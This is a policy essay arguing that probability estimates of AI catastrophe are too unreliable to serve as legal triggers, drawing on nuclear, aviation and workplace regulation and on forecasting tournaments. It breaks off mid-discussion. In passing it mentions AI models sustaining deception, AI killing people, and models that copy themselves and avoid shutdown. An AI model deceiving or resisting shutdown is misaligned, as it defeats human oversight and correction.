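# Why regulators cannot rely on aggregate probability estimates of AI catastrophe

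## What the estimates are and the argument against using them as triggers

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is a single number for the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a disaster of comparable size. Whether it comes from one person or from the pooled answers of many, it is an aggregate estimate because it covers every route to catastrophe, from engineered pandemics to machines that escape human control. Researchers, company heads and experienced forecasters have all offered such estimates, informally called p(doom), with "p" for probability. The term began as shorthand in online discussions and spread in 2023, when prominent researchers started to warn about AI in public after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model.

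Officials use these numbers too. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the remark bewildered experts.

Some researchers want to use probability estimates for more than describing an outlook. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, testified in December 2025 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as putting the extinction risk that humanity would accept at about 1 in 100 million per year. In an interview with NDTV two months later, he urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". PC Gamer reported in 2025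 that the physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. These proposals are close to a law that would use the probability as a legal trigger, meaning that a duty, a restriction or a penalty would start when the number got too high.

### Chance and ignorance

When an insurer puts a driver's chance of an accident at 5 percent a year, it means that about one in twenty similar drivers crashed each year in the past. Nobody can calculate such a rate for an event that has never happened, so a person who gives AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance by 2100 is reporting a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which she would think a bet fair. It is reasonable to hold such beliefs about one-off events, as people often do with elections and court cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that unique events can have probabilities.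 But the number alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, shows what goes missing with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One of the three has a star on it and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? Going by the sides she has seen, 1/3. If the question is how confident the evidence entitles her to be, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because only one side certainly has a star. And if the question is whether a star could come up, she might answer 4/6, since all three unseen sides may have one. (Lohn has formal names for the last two quantities, Belief and Plausibility.)

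The die has a definite chance of showing a star, which is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6 depending on how many of the hidden sides have one. The answer 1/3 assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Somebody who assumed instead that each hidden side was as likely as not to have a star would expect two and a half stars on the whole die, and would answer 5/12, or about 42 percent. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the hidden sides. The two people can settle the matter by turning the die over, or by rolling it six hundred times and counting. Nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe in either of these ways.

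Risk analysts call the randomness of the roll aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance about the sides epistemic uncertainty. Most practical questions involve both. Computer network intrusions, for instance, are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, but attackers still invent new methods. Lohn argues that ignorance is by far the larger part of the uncertainty about existential risk from AI. He gives the example of evidence that AI models keep up a deception 85 percent of the time. That frequency is measured, but the probability of catastrophe also depends on when a model would begin to deceive and how society would respond, which experts don't know.

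A Bayesian statistician, who treats all probabilities as degrees of belief, would reply that the estimate should account for ignorance too. That is a good reply for a person making her own decisions, but a statute has to bind people who would have made different assumptions about what is unknown.

### Four different outcomes

Some of the disagreement about p(doom) comes from people answering different questions. "Doom" can mean at least three things, and the legal definition of "catastrophe" adds a fourth.

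Extinction is the narrowest outcome that the estimates cover. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect long-range forecasts from AI experts and generalists. The tournament needed a definition that someone could in principle check, so it counted any event that reduces the human population below 5,000 as extinction, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes. The forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million people.

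Existential catastrophe includes both extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. If AI systems took lasting control of human affairs but kept everyone alive, many writers would count that as an existential catastrophe, although it would be neither an extinction nor a global catastrophe. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity, after which the survivors rebuilt, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A forecaster can therefore give very different probabilities for these outcomes, but she cannot consistently rate extinction as more probable than existential catastrophe, since every extinction is an existential catastrophe.

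California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The forecasters' global catastrophe would kill some sixteen million times as many people. An official who applied a published probability of "AI catastrophe" to the California definition would be using the probability of one event to judge another.

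Even when the outcome is fixed, an estimate depends on the period it covers and often on a condition. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance of extinction from AI this century if companies build superintelligent AI, a 50 percent chance that they build it, and no chance of extinction from AI otherwise. Her unconditional estimate is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, but a journalist could quote her as saying either 20 or 10 percent.

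### Three kinds of threshold

Regulators and companies already set thresholds for AI, and probability is only one measure they could use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold, each a value set in advance above which developers must take additional safety measures.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and a severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

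A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do. For example, OpenAI's safety framework has a "High" threshold for capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". The wording mentions risk, but the company tests the model's abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review that quotes the passage, found no quantitative probability for any of the specific risks in OpenAI's framework.

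A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

Risk is what people worry about, and it is harder to estimate than training compute or a model's capabilities. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a very rough guide to what a model can do. Capabilities are in turn an imperfect guide to harm, which also depends on who uses the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues would therefore have companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They want risk estimates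 to inform such decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates become more reliable.

A law that used an aggregate estimate as its trigger would set a single risk threshold for every route to disaster and every developer in the world. The aviation limit covers one class of failure in one kind of machine, and engineers can work towards it using tests of parts and long flight records. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how governments might license advanced AI, there is no reliable method of making probabilistic claims about most risks from AI, especially large-scale future harms.

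### The argument

A statute might bar companies from training more powerful models while the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 exceeds 1 percent. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put that probability at 0.1 percent and a group of worried participants put it at 25 percent. An official applying the statute would let a company go ahead if she relied on the sceptics and stop it if she relied on the worried group, even though the company, the model and the world would be the same in both cases.

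The argument against such a statute generalises from there:

1. A legal trigger must give the same verdict on the same facts whoever applies it, and officials must be able to explain the verdict to the people it binds.
2. Aggregate estimates shift by orders of magnitude with the forecaster, the question, the rule for pooling answers and the model behind the calculation.
3. No record shows which value is right.
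4. So aggregate estimates cannot decide when a law applies.

The first half of premise 1 is close to what lawmakers mean by a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics prepared at the governor's request, defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule". The regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value, and whoever is above that value faces more scrutiny. The rule is simple only if people agree on how to measure the quantity. The report warns that if they do not, progress may stall while they argue about the measurement.

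The argument needs both premises 2 and 3. Disagreement alone would not rule out using the estimates, because instruments disagree too, and engineers deal with that by finding out which ones are accurate. If one forecaster had a long record of being right about catastrophes of this kind, the law could adopt her estimate. The lack of a record would matter less if everyone's estimates were close together.

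A legislature could give every official the same figure by specifying the panel of forecasters, the exact question and the formula for combining the answers, but officials would still be unable to explain to a company why it had to stop. They could tell the company that the panel had produced a certain number. If the company asked why the law relied on that panel when another group of informed people had given an estimate 250 times lower, they could answer only that the statute required it.

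Narayanan and Kapoor argue most forcefully that a government needs to justify acting on a forecast. Someone who publishes odds for a horse race doesn't have to explain them, they observe, because people can ignore them. A government that acts on a forecast uses power over people who cannot opt out, so it owes them a justification, which the forecaster has to supply. They base this on a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". The duty to explain is stronger, they argue, when a policy imposes large and uneven burdens. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download, which would ask particular people and companies to give up something of value because of a speculative future harm.

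Read strictly, the principle would rule out many laws that governments already enforce, including most tax codes, because reasonable people reject the beliefs behind them. For triggers, a narrower version is enough: people are entitled to a measurement that does not depend on who takes it. A driver who thinks a speed limit is absurd can still accept the radar gun's reading, because she can ask for its calibration record and any other working device would have shown about the same speed. Legislatures set the limit by voting, and people who lose the vote have to live with it. People regulated on the basis of an aggregate estimate have nothing comparable to the radar reading to check.

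If no one can justify an estimate of 10 percent, no one can justify one near zero either, and people whom a company exposes to a risk might fairly ask what belief entitles it to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that high estimates bear a heavier burden of justification because, in the present debate, they are the ones people cite to support restricting freedom. This answer holds for a law triggered by a high estimate, but it is a much weaker reason for governments to leave AI alone.

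Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year is so low that both groups of forecasters put the risk above it, despite their disagreement. Even the sceptics' 0.1 percent, spread over the rest of the century, comes to more than 1 in 100,000 per year, over a thousand times the limit. A trigger set at this limit would be met every year and for every developer, whatever any company did, unless the estimates themselves collapsed. Regulators therefore could not use it to decide which developers to restrict or when. A legislature that wanted the resulting restriction could enact it outright, without referring to the probability.

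The argument against using estimates as triggers does not show that the risk is small. An estimate that nobody can verify may be too low as easily as too high, and the same ignorance that makes 1/6 a fair answer about the die means the true probability could be 4/6. Lohn thinks the extent of our ignorance about AI could justify more aggressive policy. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high and oppose restrictions on AI development, but they still write of governments that "our view isn't that they should do nothing", and they favour measures that make sense across a range of possible risks. Someone who believes AI has a one in four chance of ending civilisation and wants strict laws about it can accept the whole argument, but she would have to base those laws on something other than her estimate.

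## What a probability must satisfy to work as a legal trigger

For decades, regulators of nuclear power, aircraft and workplace chemicals have used probabilities of rare harms, mostly to choose safety rules or to check that the rules are strict enough. They then enforce the rules rather than the probabilities. Their reasons for this show what conditions a probability of AI catastrophe would have to meet before a law could depend on it.

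### Nuclear power

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, to estimate how likely serious reactor accidents were. The study came out in October 1975 and used a method now known as probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts pick a fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and list the safety systems that would have to fail before it became an accident. They use records of each system's pumps and valves to estimate how often it fails, then multiply the frequency of the fault by these failure rates. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 1,000, both should happen together about once in a million years.

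Multiplying the two failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Suppose an earthquake strong enough to wreck both the pipe and the emergency cooling strikes once in 100,000 years. The accident is then eleven times as likely as the first calculation showed, and an analyst who had forgotten earthquakes would not discover the error by checking her arithmetic.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975, announced the results with great confidence. It said in a press release that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Representative Morris Udall had misgivings, and in 1977 the NRC set up a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

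The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, partly because the data were thin and partly because nobody knew how to quantify failures with a common cause. The NRC accepted these criticisms in a statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and declared the estimate of overall accident risk unreliable.

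But the NRC kept the method. Its instructions let staff use the study's estimates to compare one design with another, where an error that affects both designs does less harm. Staff could estimate the absolute probability that a system would fail only if they had enough data on that system. They could not use the estimates as "the principal basis for any regulatory decision", and when they compared nuclear risk with other risks, they had to mention how hard it is to trust figures "well below the values set by experience". According to the NRC (2024) catalogue entry for a letter from the same period, the agency had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400 but had accepted the Lewis report.

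Ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the NRC came under pressure to say how safe a reactor had to be. In 1986 it issued a policy statement on safety goals. In the form that reactor designers now use, the average person within a mile of a plant's boundary should face an annual risk of early death from an accident of no more than 1 in 2 million. Within ten miles, the annual risk of a fatal cancer should be no more than 1 in 500,000.

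A plant that missed these goals would not automatically lose its licence. William Travers, who then ran the NRC's staff, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation". According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commissioners thought risk assessments were still too uncertain for the goals to be licensing requirements. In 1990 they told staff to apply the goals generally and "not to make specific licensing decisions". The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC presumes a plant provides if it complies with the ordinary regulations. The goals help officials judge whether those regulations are strict enough for reactors as a class.

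The policy also included a guideline that the chance of a "large release" of radioactivity should be no more than one in a million per reactor-year, but it didn't define a large release exactly. Staff worked on a definition for years and gave up in 1993, after finding that at such a low frequency any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to stand in for.

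Some of the agency's probabilities come close to triggering duties. When staff propose a new safety requirement for existing reactors, they estimate how much it would reduce the chance of damage to the reactor core. A reduction of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as substantial, and staff then compare costs and benefits. Under guidelines from 1997, staff also expect operators of plants with a core damage risk above 1 in 10,000 per year to propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it unchanged.

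The core damage estimate can work as a legal trigger because it belongs to a particular plant, and the owner can lower it by installing another pump. Engineers can also test it against experience, though they disagree about how far the record applies to any one design. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, and at least five of them had suffered severe core damage. That is at least one per 2,800 reactor-years, well above 1 in 10,000.

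The NRC has recently moved closer to regulating by probability. In a paper for the commissioners, NRC staff defended making the health goals one of several performance standards in Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. Staff had argued in 2021 that the rules could not assure adequate protection without the goals, according to a comment letter from the Breakthrough Institute, a research and advocacy group. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53*, the institute objects that the health effects are too small to measure while a plant is running, so no operator could comply.

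The NRC adopted the final rule in March 2026. The rule makes risk assessment central, but developers can choose an older licensing route instead. Those who use the new route propose their own measures of risk and must persuade the NRC to accept them. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) points out that the resulting targets are not "a real-time requirement" that an operator must keep showing it meets. Applicants still face fixed limits, such as the 25 rem radiation dose that Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes for the accidents a design must withstand.

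Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Because the middle range is wide, an estimate can be several times too high or too low and still lead to the same duty.

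Even limits a hundredfold apart would not settle what to do about AI, because the estimates fall on both sides of the upper limit. If an existential catastrophe killed everyone, the 0.1 percent that Lohn's sceptics gave for the years to 2100 would put each person's annual risk at about 1 in 74,000, which is in the British middle zone. The worried group's 25 percent would put it at about 1 in 260, almost forty times the upper limit.

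### Aviation

Engineers can show that a catastrophic equipment failure on a new airliner will happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours without flying it for billions of hours. They measure parts that fail often enough to observe, and combine the results. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft has two but needs only one, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, provided they fail independently. Engineers can make that a reasonable assumption by giving the pumps separate housings and power supplies.

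Software reliability is harder to quantify, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, explains why. A program doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and it fails when an input happens to reach one. Testers who cannot see the faults can only run the program and wait for it to fail.

How long would they have to wait? Suppose that a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need a run so long that a program with exactly that rate would get through it only 5 percent of the time:

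e^(−T / 1,000,000,000) = 0.05

T = 1,000,000,000 × 2.996 ≈ 3 billion hours

Testing one copy of the program would take about 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies day and night would take 34 years without a single failure, and the programmers would have to start again whenever they changed anything. The calculation uses Butler and Finelli's model of failure. In their own example, a program has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, and they would expect to run 10,000 copies for 114 years before seeing one failure.

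Butler and Finelli used data from a real program to test whether programmers could save time by fixing faults as they find them and extrapolating from the improvement. Removing six bugs cut the program's failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 bugs had been removed, but the last of these would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

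A second idea is to use redundancy, as with the two pumps. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the aircraft follows the majority. Say that each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. The majority will be wrong about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but it could be wrong as often as about once in 100 hours if they don't. Versions often don't fail independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow.

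Despite these results, testers can measure the reliability of some software. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing would be enough for a system that receives only one input a day, if each input takes a tenth of a second to check. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs every second. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes more generally that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

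Aviation authorities regulate how companies develop flight software. Under DO-178C, the industry standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts, the required work depends on how bad a failure would be. At the strictest level, developers must trace the code back to written requirements and test that each condition in a decision can change the result. An inspector can check whether the developers did this work, but a program that passes does not receive a failure rate, and nobody can say exactly how much safer the work makes it.

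Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, points to a drawback of that compromise. He argues that measurement is possible in at least one important kind of case, and that developers who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. He still thinks standards are unlikely to make measurement an explicit objective, because it won't be practical everywhere.

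The same arithmetic applies to AI, which has not yet caused a catastrophe. Showing from that record alone that the annual risk is below 1 percent would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

### The benzene decision

The US Supreme Court has also considered how much a regulator must know about a risk before acting on it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on workplace exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It had evidence of leukaemia at much higher levels but no good estimate of how many lives the change would save. It reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

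The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" at the existing level, one that a lower limit would reduce. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well call a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes containing benzene significant. Stevens said the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and left the agency to choose a threshold between these two probabilities, which differ by a factor of a million.

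Stevens did not require scientific certainty, and he let OSHA make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. This could give supporters of AI estimates some encouragement, because reputable scientists do give high estimates of the risk from AI. But OSHA's finding had to be about a stated exposure in workplaces it regulated, and a court had to be able to examine the evidence. When OSHA again set the limit at 1 part per million in 1987, it relied on studies of leukaemia among workers who had breathed benzene for years.

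OSHA also needed the probability only to justify the rule. An employer complies by keeping benzene in the air below the limit, and an inspector checks this with an air sampler, so neither has to estimate anyone's chance of leukaemia.

Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the evidence did not allow a precise estimate, and that workers would bear the risk while scientists looked for one. His objection matters for people who want strict AI laws. If a law lets officials act only after they have established a probability, a company can challenge the number in court, and it is more likely to win the weaker the science is. A probability trigger could therefore leave a dangerous technology unregulated because nobody understood it.

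### One number for every developer

No AI developer can control the probability of AI catastrophe the way a reactor's owner can lower the risk from that reactor or an employer can ventilate a workshop. That probability also depends on other developers, governments, criminals and luck.

Suppose a law halts the training of new models while the total risk of catastrophe is above 5 percent, and five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent, so all five have to stop. If one developer makes its models perfectly safe, the total falls to 7.8 percent, and that developer still has to stop. The total drops below 5 percent only when three developers are perfectly safe, and then the other two may start training again even though their own risk hasn't changed. If three of the five are abroad and change nothing,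 the two at home can't get the total below 5 percent even by making their models perfectly safe.

Laws can work with totals that no single firm controls, provided regulators can measure them. Bank regulators can add up the loans on banks' books and make every bank hold more capital when lending across the economy grows too fast. US air-quality law limits the pollution in a whole region's air, and the states then divide the reductions among factories and other sources. Here too, regulators can measure both the air in a city and the smoke from a chimney.

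Nobody can divide up the risk of AI catastrophe this way. The equal shares of 2 percent were made up for the example, and real shares would depend on one another. When one developer slows down for safety, its competitors may relax or rush to take its customers, so the total risk could rise or fall.

An aggregate estimate could at most trigger a duty for every developer at once. A legislature might want that as an emergency power, but it would still need another way to distinguish careful developers from reckless ones. A developer who expected to be stopped either way would have little reason to be careful.

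### A forecast that changes the outcome

Legislatures pass safety laws to change what happens, which causes trouble when a law depends on a forecast of what will happen. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent if the government does nothing and 2 percent if it restricts AI, and the law requires restrictions whenever the forecast is above 5 percent.

A forecaster who publishes 8 percent triggers the restrictions, which bring the risk down to 2 percent and make her forecast wrong. If she publishes 2 percent, the restrictions don't apply and the risk stays at 8 percent. No other forecast can be correct, since the risk is always either 2 or 8 percent.

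She would be wrong to forecast 5 percent on the ground that the government is as likely to act as not. The law imposes no restrictions at exactly 5 percent, and without them the risk is 8 percent. Her forecast would be right only if officials had discretion and imposed restrictions half the time when they saw that number. Discretion can make a consistent forecast possible, but a company could then no longer tell from the published number whether the law applied to it.

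The problem arises only when the restrictions are strong enough to bring the risk below the threshold. If they could reduce it only from 8 to 6 percent, and 6 percent were still above the threshold, a forecast of 6 percent would be consistent, because it would trigger the restrictions and the risk would then be 6 percent.

Annual forecasts would not help much. Once the restrictions had reduced the risk to 2 percent, they would lapse, the risk would return to 8 percent, and the restrictions would take effect again. The legislature could make them permanent after the first high forecast, but then one mistaken forecast would bind developers indefinitely.

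A better solution is to estimate how likely a catastrophe is if the government does not impose the restrictions. That estimate stays at 8 percent whether or not the restrictions follow, so the forecaster can publish it without contradicting herself. Engineers do something similar when they estimate how much damage a river would cause without a new dam.

Once the government acts, nobody can find out whether the conditional estimate of 8 percent was right, because the world without restrictions never comes about. Someone also has to define doing nothing, by specifying whether existing laws stay in force, whether companies keep their voluntary safeguards, and whether other governments act. Two forecasters who make different assumptions about these could give different numbers without disagreeing about AI.

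Defining the 9.6 percent in the five-developer example as the risk if the government does nothing removes the circularity, but the attribution problem remains. A developer that makes its models perfectly safe lowers the number only to 7.8 percent, and still has to stop. To treat developers separately, officials would have to estimate the difference between the total risk if a given developer trains its model and the total risk if it does not. In this example the difference is 1.8 percentage points, while Lohn's two groups of forecasters were almost 25 points apart on the total.

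### Five tests

A probability needs to pass five tests before it can decide when a law applies:

1. The outcome is defined. People can agree on what would count as the event, over what period and under what conditions. The NRC never managed this for a "large release".
2. Competent people get similar answers. They may differ a little, but two assessors with the same evidence should usually end up on the same side of the legal limit.
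3. Evidence can correct the number. Tests or experience can show within a useful time that it is wrong. A pump's failure rate passes this test, and a one in a billion failure rate for flight software does not.
4. The people under the duty can change the number. If a company makes its own product safer, the number that decides its duties goes down.
5. The law does not make the number false. The forecast specifies what the government is assumed to do, so that it still makes sense after the law takes effect.

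## How far forecasters disagree

The best evidence on whether competent people agree about the risk of AI catastrophe comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and practised forecasters answered the same questions, had months to argue about them, and were paid for arguing and forecasting well. At the end, the two groups still disagreed nearly as much as they had at the start.

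### The tournament

The institute recruited 169 people. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The other 80 were experts on threats to humanity, 32 of them on AI. From June to October 2022, the participants debated 59 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, and typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes a forecasting exercise with four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the merged teams debated and revised again. Finally, the merged teams read one another's forecasts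 and reasoning, and their members could change their answers.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. Forecasters who correctly predicted extinction by 2100 could never be paid, so for later dates the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and scored higher the closer those predictions were. To encourage persuasion, the organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

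Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports each group's median answer. A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
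| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about 8 times the superforecasters'. The ratio rises to 37 for extinction by 2050 and 200 for extinction by 2030. It is largest for the nearest date because the experts saw a small chance of disaster within eight years and the superforecasters saw almost none.

Participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to make the effort to find them, and humans would fight back. Those who gave high estimates listed many possible methods, from engineered diseases to nuclear weapons, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. They also expected that a self-improving AI could find methods nobody had listed.

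The two sides also disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive. To check how much this mattered, the organisers ran a survey after the tournament that asked people to suppose AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do.

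Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some participants later blamed fatigue, since the groups had already been working for months when they met, and others blamed the written comment threads. They might have made more progress in person.

### Inside the groups

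The medians hide most of the disagreement. In the raw answers, which the institute published, six superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

The range stays enormous even without the extreme answers, which can come from a single unusual participant or, like "1 in 100 billion", may mean little more than "no". If we set aside the zeros and then drop the highest and lowest 5 percent of all participants' answers, the rest run from about 1 in a million to about 37 percent.

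The AI experts also disagreed with one another. Apart from two much lower answers, their estimates for 2100 were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Their estimates for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. Superforecasters also differed sharply about 2030. One began the tournament by putting the chance of extinction by then at 21.9 percent, while the group's final median was 1 in a million.

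A legislature therefore couldn't settle the matter by choosing between experts and superforecasters. If it chose experts, it would still have to decide which ones to trust.

### A trigger at 1 percent

Take the statute that bars training above a 1 percent risk, and let the risk be extinction from AI by 2100. Whether the bar applies depends on whose estimate officials use:

| Whose estimate | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Does the bar apply? |
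|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | No |
| AI experts, median | 3% | Yes |
| General public, median | 2% | Yes |
| Top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, median | 0.088% | No |
| Top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score, median | 0.24% | No |
| All participants with non-zero answers, 5th percentile | about 0.0001% | No |
| All participants with non-zero answers, median | about 1% | Unclear |
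| All participants with non-zero answers, 95th percentile | about 37% | Yes |

At least half of the superforecasters would let companies continue, and at least half of the AI experts would stop them, though neither group would be unanimous. If the AI experts' answers were spread as evenly as they appear to be, about a third of these experts would also let companies continue.

The median answer across all participants is almost exactly 1 percent, so the drafters' choice of "above" or "at least" could decide whether it meets a 1 percent threshold. The public's answer is even less reliable, because changing the question format shifted their estimate of the risk of extinction from all causes by a factor of about a million.

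Officials might try to settle the disagreement by relying on the AI experts who were best at predicting other people's answers, a test called reciprocal scoring. This would lower the experts' estimate from 3 percent to 0.24 percent, based on the answers of five people. Some evidence suggests that people who do well on reciprocal scoring also make accurate short-range forecasts, but Hadshar notes that nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones. Superforecasters did better than experts on reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. They are a small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may only reflect familiarity with one another's views.

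To choose a different threshold that puts 95 percent of the people who gave non-zero answers on the same side, the legislature would have to set it below about 1 in a million or above about 37 percent. The lower threshold would stop everyone now and probably for good, while the higher one would let companies continue at a one-in-three risk of extinction.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

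In April and May 2023, the institute made a second attempt to find out why people disagreed. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, because their views were far apart. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project, recommended worried experts, as did others in effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously. Lohn took his estimates of 0.1 and 25 percent from this study.

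The question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

By the end of the debate, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the worried group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. The debate itself explained little of even this small change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that six worried participants lowered their estimates, and that three of them attributed the change to the attention politicians and the public had started to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

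The organisers recruited people who disagreed, so the size of the gap is not a fair measure of how much informed people disagree. The gap's persistence is more informative. Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, discussed four possible explanations for its persistence in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

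One possible explanation for the disagreement was that the participants hadn't engaged properly or hadn't understood each other. Karger thinks the evidence is against this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. He also sees no sign that 1,000 hours of work would have brought agreement where 50 to 100 hours had not.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they could wait and see who was right. The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning the questions whose answers would most change their estimates. Most of these answers were due by 2030. The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether an independent testing body would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On the institute's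 measure, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

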